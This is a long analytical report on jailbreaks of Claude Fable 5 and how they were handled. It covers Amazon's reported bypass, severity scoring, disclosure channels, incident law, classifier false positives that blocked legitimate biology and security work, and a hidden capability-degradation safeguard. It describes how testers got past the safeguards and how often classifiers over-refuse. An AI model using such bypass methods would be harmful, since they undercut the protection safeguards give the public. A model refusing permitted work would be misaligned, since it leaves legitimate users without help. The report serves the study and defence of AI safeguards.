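CNAS reports that while Fable 5 was offline, Anthropic described the finding as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said the evidence for it was only verbal. The administration said a highly credible and trusted partner had reported the jailbreak. Both accounts could be true, because a credible partner can report a minor problem. Vouching for the source gave the public little idea of how much an attacker could gain from the jailbreak.

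Anthropic then reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, and tested whether other models could do the same things. Several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had allowed only routine defensive work within the safety margin, which consists of probably harmless requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose.

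Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty program, reviewed parts of Amazon's report and discussed them on a security podcast. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the newsletter Resilient Cyber, cites her to support Anthropic's view that the model had done routine defensive work and shown no unique offensive ability.

The comparison with weaker models is good evidence of what Amazon's researchers obtained, but it is less informative about what someone else could have obtained with the same bypass. Researchers can show that a safeguard fails without asking for the hardest thing the model can do. To find out how much the bypass unlocks, testers would have to try it on tasks that only Mythos 5 can complete. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of Mythos 5's unique cyber abilities, but does not explain how it checked. The weaker models may also have had help, since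 a tester who already knows about a vulnerability knows which code to show them.

Amazon's report followed earlier evidence that testers could get past Fable 5's safeguards. According to CNAS, Anthropic reported in its model card that the UK AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic still wrote on 30 June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, so it presumably did not consider the institute's jailbreak universal.

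### The repair and its cost

Anthropic trained a new safety classifier on the behaviour described in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead. In the remaining cases, Anthropic says, the answer may contain some information but not enough detail to help an attacker. According to the company, researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the original and repaired safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order.

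A tester who wants to be 95% confident that a classifier blocks at least 99% of attempts needs to see it block about 300 in a row. If it blocks exactly 99%, an attacker who tries 100 independent variations has a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). Real variations are not independent, and an account with 99 blocked attempts should attract a review. The 99% figure also applies only to the technique Amazon reported.

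The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase when it announced the repair. It promised to reduce these false positives over time. If 3 million of the hypothetical service's 10 million daily exchanges involved code, a rise of 0.1 percentage points in their false positive rate would interrupt 3,000 more of them a day.

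By Anthropic's account, the repair prevented little harm because attackers could already get the same help from weaker models. Its main benefit was probably helping to end the suspension. An operator able to show quickly and convincingly that the finding was minor might have avoided the 19 days offline and some of the extra false positives.

### What Fable 5 should and shouldn't block

One obstacle to agreement was that outsiders didn't know exactly which requests the classifiers were supposed to stop. After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published four categories of cyber use with examples of each:

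| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, building or spreading malware, stealing data | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trustworthy users |
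| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing malware, responding to incidents | Allow, though some false positives will occur |

Defenders also do some of the things in the prohibited category, such as testing whether an attacker could evade their antivirus software. Anthropic blocks these uses anyway because it thinks they help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk work is different because professionals do it every day, and its legitimacy depends on who is doing it and whether the system's owner has agreed. A classifier that reads only the conversation can't check either.

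The cyber classifiers don't cover scams without malware, cheating in games or getting past bot-detection tests, although other classifiers may block some of these. Anthropic also doesn't try to stop users from getting Claude to reveal its system prompt, since the company publishes those prompts itself. Reporting this as a jailbreak therefore doesn't show that the cyber safeguards failed.

Amazon's finding may span two of the categories. If weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, finding them was low-risk dual use. But Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk and says it blocks automatic exploit generation, with no exception for exploits that other models can write. It therefore seems the classifiers should have blocked the single exploit demonstration, even if it gave attackers nothing new. Because a safeguard can fail at its stated job without causing much danger, an operator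 has to judge the severity of a failure separately from whether one occurred.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which Anthropic published as a draft, has five levels. CJS-0 is for findings that are merely informational and CJS-4 is for critical ones, with low, medium and high severity in between. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on the total of four scores:

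| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools can do the same | Even experts work much faster, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works on | It works on only one vulnerability | It works on many |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
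| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is already public |

The score for capability gain depends on how much security expertise the model supplies, while the score for ease of weaponization depends on how much skill with language models the user needs. If a jailbroken model lists 50 vulnerabilities and only two are real, the attacker needs security expertise to identify the real ones, so the score for capability gain is lower.

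Adding the scores makes sense if each point stands for a multiplication. Suppose one extra point on any axis makes the expected harm three times as great. A jailbreak that scores one point higher on two axes is then nine times as harmful, and the total of the scores behaves like a logarithm of the harm:

log(a × b × c × d) = log a + log b + log c + log d.

The factor of three is invented, but Anthropic does call the scale logarithmic in spirit. Because the scores are added rather than multiplied, a famous, easy and broad jailbreak could get a high total even if it gave attackers no new ability. To prevent this, Anthropic stops scoring when capability gain is zero and rates the jailbreak CJS-0.

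The total sets a minimum level, but people can assign a higher one if they think the formula underestimates the danger. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to do so. The model may have produced something dangerous enough to need a response by itself, the weakness may take a long time to fix, or the jailbreak may become much worse when combined with another that is still open.

This rule makes it harder for a company to excuse its own product, because the company can't calculate a high level and then argue it down. But the company still chooses the four scores, and capability gain can decide the result by itself. If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models was right, Amazon's finding would score zero for capability gain and be CJS-0. If the government thought those models needed more help from an expert, it could give a higher score. The two sides would still disagree, but they would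 know which test to run next.

Anthropic also promised to respond according to severity. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks, it will begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity. A long dispute like the one in June could therefore still delay the response. Anthropic is also setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

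### The same behaviour, scored in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in a logging tool that much business software uses. The flaw became public in December 2021. In two hypothetical examples, a jailbroken model finds it that month, when no other tool or model could. In another, a jailbroken model finds it today, when every security scanner detects it.

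Here is how the rules apply to a jailbreak that can find only this flaw and that a trusted reporter has kept secret:

| Step | December 2021 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | High, because nothing else can find the flaw | 0, because every scanner can |
| Breadth | 0, because it works on one vulnerability | Not scored |
| Ease of weaponization | Depends on the effort needed | Not scored |
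| Discoverability | 0, because the technique is secret | Not scored |
| Result | The total sets the minimum level, which people can then raise | CJS-0 |

The model does the same thing in both columns, and only the alternatives available to an attacker differ. The 2021 column also shows why the formula needs a way to raise the level, because two zeros keep the total low even though the model has found a flaw in software used around the world. Anthropic's first example of a reason to raise a level is a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely deployed software, which is the case here.

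A jailbreak's score can drop from a severe level to CJS-0 without breaking the rule against lowering a score, because the second score is a new assessment against newer tools. Operators should therefore date every score. A secret jailbreak also needs a new score if someone publishes it, because its discoverability then rises from zero to the maximum.

Measuring a jailbreak against existing tools could understate the danger if companies compare their jailbroken models with one another's. Suppose two companies' models can both be jailbroken into finding the same dangerous flaws. Each company could say that attackers gain nothing from its model because they could use the other, and both jailbreaks would score zero while the danger remained. The comparison is more convincing if the other tools give the same help without a jailbreak, or if their makers can no longer withdraw them, as with a model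 that people have already downloaded.

### Lessons from scoring software flaws

Anthropic modelled its scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. The newsletter Resilient Cyber welcomes a common scale for jailbreaks but warns against repeating the mistakes made with CVSS. Many organisations used the severity score alone to decide what to repair first, although it did not measure whether anyone was exploiting the flaw or could reach the affected system. Resilient Cyber cites research that found this method no better than choosing flaws at random. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has replaced CVSS-based repair rules for federal agencies with a decision framework.

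CJS avoids part of this problem because it accounts for what attackers can already do and how easily they can obtain the technique. None of its four axes measures whether anyone is using the jailbreak, although Anthropic's example of the most severe class does include active use. Security teams have a separate system that estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a software flaw within 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, organisations that use it can cover the same risk with one eighth of the repair effort. An AI operator may be able to measure use directly, because the attacks run on its own servers and it can search its stored conversations for the reported technique and count the accounts that have used it.

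The danger of a jailbreak also depends on where the model is deployed. The newsletter Resilient Cyber compares a chatbot that answers customers' questions with an agent that can change a company's live systems. The same jailbreak could embarrass the company in the first case and shut down its business in the second. CJS gives both the same score, so customers would have to adjust it themselves. Few organisations did that with CVSS, and the newsletter predicts the same for CJS.

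CNAS proposes judging a jailbreak by its universality, its depth, the danger of what it unlocks, and how many people can obtain or reproduce it. Depth means whether the jailbreak works in one exchange, a longer conversation or a long task that the model carries out as an agent. CJS has no separate axis for depth, although a jailbreak that keeps working throughout a long task is much more useful for a cyberattack than one that produces a single answer.

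0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* uses a formula in which a jailbreak's score is

10 × (0.25 × share of vendors affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.3 × share of subjects it works on + 0.3 × average fidelity of the answers).

In its example, a jailbreak affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, works on 2 of 3 subjects and has a fidelity of 80%, for a score of 6.95. An operator can use the vendor count to see how many other companies need a warning, which CJS leaves out. But the formula has no term for what attackers could already do, so a jailbreak used to search for Log4Shell would get the same score in 2021 and today.

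Resilient Cyber also worries that companies would be grading failures of their own products. It would prefer that an independent body maintain the scale, such as OWASP, a nonprofit with a draft scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. CNAS would have CAISI and the National Security Agency assess severity for the US government. A government assessor has no product to protect, but it may have its own reasons to overstate a danger. Publishing the evidence behind a score would help whether a company or the government assigns it.

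In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also proposed a common scale for rating jailbreaks, modelled on CVSS. It grades them by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. These criteria overlap with Anthropic's axes, and a shared scale would make it easier to compare different companies' reports.

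### Where a researcher can send a jailbreak

A severity scale is useful only if reports reach someone who can act on them. In AI Frontiers, the researcher Rich Barton-Cooper and FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, compared the companies' channels in August 2026. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks:

| Channel | Who can report | Payment | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
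| Anthropic's bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks | Accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement | $1,500 to $26,000 in 2025 | Only with the company's consent, even after a fix |
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement | Yes | Only with the company's consent |
| Anthropic's HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | None | Allowed once the researcher and Anthropic agree on timing |

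In 2025 Anthropic paid the most for high-quality jailbreaks that worked across many weapons questions. The four people who had answered every question in its public challenge needed an average of about 50 hours, so the top prize came to $520 an hour for someone who succeeded. If only one in five skilled people succeeds, the average is about $104 an hour. Anthropic said it would watch black markets and might raise the prizes if a jailbreak seemed to be worth more there.

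Researchers can use the HackerOne programme without signing an agreement, and can send the same jailbreak to other affected companies. But the programme doesn't pay them, even though Anthropic has written that a lack of well-paid legitimate channels could encourage people to sell jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure after the suspension explains why the cyber programme is so much more open than the weapons bounty. This is plausible, but a weapons report can also contain dangerous answers that nobody should publish, which is a good reason for at least some secrecy.

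But the agreements go further than that, and may prevent researchers who sign them from telling a second company that the same jailbreak works on its model, or from discussing the problem publicly after the first company has fixed it. Moussouris has asked why anyone would sign an agreement to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially when payment isn't guaranteed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would have the agreements cover only full prompts and harmful answers, and let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. They would also allow reports to governments and other affected companies.

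Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google points users to the feedback buttons in its products, where users cannot describe a method or track a report. SpaceXAI gives an email address for reports. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had explained how to build a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

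In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house to receive reports all year, grade them by one standard and warn every affected company at once. Software security has had something similar since 1988 in CERT/CC, a coordination centre at the Software Engineering Institute. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, an open tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process, but it works only if the companies respond. Gleave's organisation tests models for many of these companies, so he and Barton-Cooper know the problem first-hand and have an interest in how the companies solve it.

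### A report from receipt to publication

When a researcher reports that a cyber jailbreak works on a company's newest model, the company should acknowledge the report, give the researcher a contact and ask who else knows the technique. It should also start searching its traffic immediately, since an attacker may have found the same weakness earlier.

Reproducing a jailbreak takes repeated attempts because models don't always give the same answer. If the technique works 30% of the time, an engineer who tries it three times has a 34% chance of seeing it fail every time and might wrongly reject the report. With ten attempts, the chance falls to about 3%. The number of attempts needed also helps to score ease of weaponization. CNAS also recommends reproducing variants of the attack and testing it on models across the industry.

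These tests supply much of the evidence for the severity score. The engineers try the jailbreak on different tasks to measure breadth, then try the unblocked tasks with other tools to measure capability gain. They should include tasks that only the new model can complete, to avoid the uncertainty that remained after Amazon's report. An outside cybersecurity expert should check the scores if the result is disputed or severe.

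In 2025 Anthropic expected to fix many jailbreaks within one to ten days by adjusting its classifiers. Attacks that revealed a fundamental weakness might need new kinds of defence, which would take weeks to months. The choice of fix depended on whether the technique was public, how broad and effective it was, and how much work and disruption to legitimate users each fix would involve. A company facing a severe jailbreak could block some legitimate requests for a few days while it trains a more precise classifier. It may be better to fix a CJS-0 jailbreak in the next regular update.

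The company then retests the repaired system as it would after any other update. The researcher who found the jailbreak is a good person to try to break the repair. After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic also promised to share new safeguards with government partners for them to test independently.

Jailbreaks are harder to publish than ordinary software flaws. A software company can announce a flaw together with the update that fixes it, but a detailed description of a jailbreak may help people attack other companies' models or find a variant that the fix misses. An AI company can still publish how severe the jailbreak was, when it was reported, how long the fix took and what kinds of harm were involved. If every company did this, outsiders could see whether fixes were getting faster without learning how to attack a model.

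### Why a jailbreak is harder to patch than a software bug

An engineer can usually trace a software bug to specific code, correct it, and run a test to show that the same input no longer causes the fault. A safety classifier instead learns from examples to distinguish harmful text from harmless text, and no training set contains every way of asking for something. A repair changes how the classifier treats requests similar to the reported attack but leaves unknown weaknesses elsewhere. It can also flag harmless requests that resemble the attack, as Anthropic's repair did with ordinary coding requests.

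In June 2026, Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the US standards agency, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Resilient Cyber takes this to mean that better engineering will never eliminate jailbreaks. But the proof doesn't show how much work an attacker needs to find one. A safeguard that takes an expert months to defeat is far more useful than one that takes ten minutes.

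Google has argued that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, and gives this as a reason not to run a disclosure programme for them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Peng and colleagues' experiments with generated variants support Barton-Cooper and Gleave's view for attacks that resemble the reported one. Google's argument is stronger for new kinds of attack, but a company needs reports to find out whether an attack is of a new kind.

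An AI operator that runs the model on its own servers can protect every user as soon as it switches on a new classifier. This is a big advantage over software companies, because many of their customers take months to install a patch and some never do. The operator loses this advantage if people can download the model, since they can then run it without the classifiers.

### Incident-reporting duties in the EU and California

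Laws in the EU and California require AI companies to report some incidents, but they usually don't cover a jailbreak that has caused no harm. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computation to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, deaths or injuries after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer.

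The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, sets deadlines for the first report. A company has two days if its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of the model, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published a template for company safety policies that draws on both the code and SB 53, but warns that the template may not fully comply with either.

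Amazon's researchers found vulnerabilities without attacking anyone, so neither law would apparently have required Anthropic to report their jailbreak. The duties would apply if, for example, criminals used a similar jailbreak to shut down a hospital. Even then, the EU code's deadlines start when the company learns that its model was involved. The hospital may never know that the attackers used AI, so a company that doesn't search its own traffic could go months without finding out.

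Companies may also have a reason not to investigate risks too closely. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that a written record of a known risk could later help someone suing the company to prove negligence. Requiring companies to report only after serious harm does little to change this. Anthropic has voluntarily promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, whether or not anyone has been hurt. However, Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are significant, and neither California nor the EU can enforce the promise.

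## Refusals of legitimate biology and security work

Safeguards against misuse also block harmless work. When Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, its safeguards blocked almost everything a biologist might ask. Anthropic has since narrowed the model's biology and cybersecurity classifiers, and it now gives some vetted scientists and security teams a version with looser classifiers.

### Why Anthropic blocked almost all biology

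Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic said it no longer trusted this approach because it was worried that well-resourced attackers would seek help with very risky research, and because its models had become better at practical science. In one test, Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 but with fewer safeguards, predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell better than specialised protein models did, although Anthropic had not trained it for the task. Researchers use this kind of virus to deliver gene therapies, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

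Fable 5 therefore passed most biology and chemistry requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and told the user about the switch. Anthropic expected this to frustrate legitimate biology users, but later explained that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

According to the company, the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions. The Hacker News (2026) noted that this figure covers every fallback, including correct ones, so the share of sessions with a false positive must be lower.

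Security workers were among the first to complain. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told the trade publication CSO that Fable 5 had rerouted his routine work on incident response, attack detection and basic forensics. Anthropic means to allow this kind of defensive work. Even Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

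In the drug industry's trade press, pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* also covered the dispute, contrasting Anthropic's claims for the model in drug discovery with the rerouting of biology and chemistry questions. The best-known critics were AI researchers rather than biologists, though some objected on behalf of medical research. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's project to build an AI scientist, complained that people using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help.

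### A test with 120 exam questions

Complaints identify the kinds of work that safeguards interrupt, but not how often it happens. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes a small outside test of this. The testers took 15 multiple-choice questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions, and put them to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43:

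| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The blocked questions included one about natural selection among giraffes and one about how long muscles take to restore their energy stores after hard exercise.

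The overall block rate of 36% depends on which subjects the testers chose. Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43 of 60 questions (72%) in the four subjects that involve biology, chemistry or medicine. The overall rate would have been lower if the test had included more mathematics questions.

Fifteen questions per subject is also a very small sample, and the testers took the first 15 in each list rather than choosing at random. They stress that the safeguards blocked high-school biology more often than virology, but the difference is only four questions. A gap that large would turn up about one time in ten even if the true block rates were equal. The high-school biology result is firmer, because blocking all 15 questions would be unlikely unless the true block rate for such questions was above about 80%.

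Most of the biology blocks, which the testers call a misfire, were probably intentional, because Anthropic had decided to block nearly all biology. Students would find them just as annoying either way.

None of those 15 computer security questions triggered a block, but Lee's everyday work did. The cyber classifiers seem to react to practical tasks rather than textbook knowledge, so exam questions are a poor way to measure how they affect security workers.

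The testers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and instead of an answer from Opus 4.8 they got an error message that their request appeared to violate the usage policy. When several AI agents share a long task, one such error can halt the whole job, and a percentage doesn't capture that disruption. Anthropic can retune its classifiers at any time without changing the model, so the results reflect the settings on the day of the test.

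### How an average under 5% can hide a rate of 90%

Here is an invented service with a million sessions a day:

| Users | Sessions | Sessions with a fallback | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists and chemists | 20,000 | 18,000 | 90% |
| Security workers | 10,000 | 5,000 | 50% |
| Everyone else | 970,000 | 19,400 | 2% |
| All | 1,000,000 | 42,400 | 4.2% |

The operator could truthfully announce that its safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions even if biologists found the model almost useless for their work. If a group accounts for a share w of all sessions, safeguards can trigger in up to 5%/w of that group's sessions without pushing the overall rate above 5%. For a group with a tenth of all sessions, they could trigger in half of the group's sessions, and for a group with less than a twentieth, they could trigger in every one.

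Counting by session also treats one interruption the same as fifty. Long sessions are more likely to include at least one. If each request has a probability f of triggering a fallback and the requests are independent, a session with n requests has at least one fallback with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

For f = 2% and n = 50, the chance of at least one interruption in a session is 64%. A programmer who gives an agent long tasks could therefore see interruptions in most sessions, even though the classifier passes 98% of the requests. Users would learn much more from rates per request for each kind of work than from an average over all sessions.

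### The safeguard that users couldn't see

Fable 5 launched with another safeguard that gave no notice. It covered frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large language models or designing chips for them. According to Anthropic's system card, quoted by Willison (2026) in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Anthropic wanted to limit Fable 5's help with such work because recent models can speed up their own development. Fable 5 would keep answering rather than fall back to another model, but Anthropic would make its answers less effective, for example by modifying the prompt, adjusting the model's activations or making small changes to its weights.

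Anthropic expected this safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent 0.1% of all traffic, the safeguard would affect about 30% of their requests. They probably send more, which would lower that percentage, but the affected requests could still be a large part of their work.

Critics, including AI safety experts who usually agree with Anthropic, found the passage in the 319-page document within hours, according to Goldman (2026) in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called the policy "appalling" and said it made Anthropic look anti-science and therefore anti-safety. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group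 Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging everyone else who tried to do the same.

On 10 June, the day after launch, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

There are strong reasons to tell users when a safeguard has intervened. Users who know can switch to another tool, rephrase the question or complain. Otherwise they may build on a bad answer. For instance, a safety researcher measuring how well Fable 5 can repair a training system would record the weakened answer as the model's real ability. The operator would also receive fewer reports of false positives, since people can't report the ones they don't notice.

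The case for secrecy is the same as for Facebook's hidden blocks on phishers. Without a notice, attackers have to judge from the answer itself whether an attempt has failed. An AI developer can run the code and measure the result, so hiding the safeguard would have gained Anthropic relatively little in AI development. Someone trying to make a biological weapon might need months in a laboratory to discover that the instructions were bad. Secrecy would protect the public more in biology, but it would also put honest users in more danger, because a doctor or vaccine researcher can't quickly check a subtly wrong answer either.

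### The August revision of the biology classifier

Anthropic spent several weeks revising Fable 5's biology classifier and announced the result on 7 August. It first rewrote the rules in the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, and experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Anthropic then produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. Before release, it checked that the new version still generally triggered on harmful content and dual-use research while allowing a wider range of harmless requests.

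In Anthropic's tests, the revision cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Students and people with questions about their symptoms benefited most, and health professionals could get more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model, which by then was Opus 5. Constantin (2026) also reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the dual-use restrictions remained. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

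Anthropic uses captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, to illustrate the difficulty. To develop it, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. A classifier given only their questions might reasonably flag them as an attempt to poison someone.

An 85% reduction in fallbacks can therefore leave researchers with as many as before. Suppose the old classifier caused 100 fallbacks, 88 on everyday health and school questions and 12 on professional research. If the revision removes 85 of the everyday fallbacks and none of the research ones, researchers still have 12 of the 15 that remain.

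Anthropic has also described the 85% figure in two ways. In August it said the revision reduced biology-related fallbacks by 85%, which would include correct blocks. In September, in *Made with Fable 5.1*, it said the classifiers fire 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The second statement covers only the questions that the revision was meant to help. Both could be true if those questions caused most of the fallbacks, but the first would be more impressive.

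An operator can reduce fallbacks by permitting more requests, by making the classifier better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, or by raising the threshold and accepting more misses. Anthropic says it allowed more harmless requests and that the classifier became better at subtle distinctions, but its August announcement didn't include a false negative rate for either the old or the new version. If the new classifier missed 2% of harmful requests and the old one 1%, users would notice no difference and the 85% figure would be the same. A classifier that "generally" triggers on dangerous content could have any of a wide range of miss rates.

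### What 60% fewer cyber interventions could mean

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September with revised cybersecurity classifiers. Anthropic told Claude Code users to expect around 60% fewer interventions per session than with the previous safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

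Part of the reduction comes from a change in the rules. Fable 5.1 may look for software vulnerabilities, which Fable 5's safeguards had blocked. Exploit writing, penetration testing and the search for flaws in compiled programs still go to Opus models. Here are two invented cases that both produce a 60% reduction:

| Reason for the intervention | Case A, before | Case A, after | Case B, before | Case B, after |
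|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking for vulnerabilities, now allowed | 20 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Ordinary coding, always meant to be allowed | 60 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Writing exploits and similar work, still blocked | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| All | 100 | 40 | 100 | 40 |

In case A, two thirds of the mistaken interruptions to ordinary coding disappear. In case B, the classifier is no more accurate on ordinary coding than before, and the whole reduction comes from permitting something that used to be blocked. Both changes help the people affected, but only case A means Anthropic has become better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

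An operator can separate the two effects by running the old and new classifiers on the same stored requests and comparing only those that both sets of rules treat alike. Any improvement on those requests is a gain in accuracy. For the newly permitted requests, the question is whether permitting them was wise. Anthropic regards finding vulnerabilities as defensive work that makes software safer, though attackers need to find them too.

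Anthropic's emergency repair in July had added false positives in ordinary coding, so part of the 60% reduction may only undo that increase. However, Anthropic says in the Fable 5.1 system card that the new safeguards cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. Because of their wide safety margin, the new classifiers are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

Anthropic published more about cyber misses than about biology misses. It reported that Fable 5.1 scored perfectly on the coverage test of harmful examples, and that neither its staff nor its outside testers had found a jailbreak of critical severity. This is reasonable evidence that the wider permissions didn't create an obvious vulnerability.

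In the November versions, the safeguards seem to lower scores only slightly on at least one benchmark. Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% on a set of scientific research tasks, and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. The 0.7-point difference could also be chance, and the scores again average over many kinds of science.

### Trusted access for vetted users

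Since a classifier that reads only the conversation can't check who is asking, Anthropic and OpenAI also vet users whose work involves dual-use requests.

In April 2026 Anthropic promised a Cyber Verification Program for security professionals whose work its safeguards would interrupt. By August, SecurityWeek reported, the program gave vetted organisations looser safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models but not yet on Mythos. On 6 October Anthropic expanded the program to three tiers so that a team can apply for the level of access its work needs. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), each tier includes Mythos 5.1 and later models, and the partners who had received the first Mythos model move to the Specialized Access tier.

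Biologists waited longer for access. In June Anthropic said some biomedical researchers would get it within weeks. By 27 August, 11 weeks after launch, it had enrolled its first participants, but other biology and chemistry researchers still had to use Opus models. The resulting Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, loosens the biology safeguards and keeps the rest. By November scientists could apply through it to use Mythos 5.2.

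OpenAI has similar programmes for cybersecurity and biology. *Claude Mythos vs GPT-5.5-Cyber* describes two levels of OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber as of mid-2026. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says that the standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

| Programme | Who qualifies | What it unlocks | What stays blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
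| Anthropic, cyber | Vetted security teams, in three tiers | Opus, Sonnet and Mythos models with fewer cyber blocks | Depends on the tier |
| Anthropic, life sciences | Vetted life-science professionals | The same model families with looser biology safeguards | Everything the other safeguards cover, including cyber misuse |
| OpenAI, cyber, first level | Users with a verified identity, an organisation that vouches for them and a well-secured account | GPT-5.5 for code review, malware analysis and checking patches | Stealing credentials, deploying malware and attacking other people's systems |
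| OpenAI, cyber, second level | The same checks, for authorised attack testing | GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model | The same as at the first level |
| OpenAI, life sciences | Selected institutions with a service agreement and suitable biosafety and security controls | A less restricted version of OpenAI's services | OpenAI takes a cautious approach to dual-use work |

By November OpenAI also had a GPT-6 Cyber model, which appears in Anthropic's benchmark comparison for Mythos 5.2.

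### Who is left out

These programmes favour large institutions. A university with a biosafety committee and an OpenAI contract can qualify for OpenAI's life-science programme, while an independent researcher or a small charity may not. Access also depends on country. When Mythos 5.1 launched in September, only a set of US organisations could use it, though Anthropic was working with the US government to add domestic and international partners. According to CX Today, financial institutions in the UK and elsewhere were reportedly frustrated at not getting earlier Mythos models.

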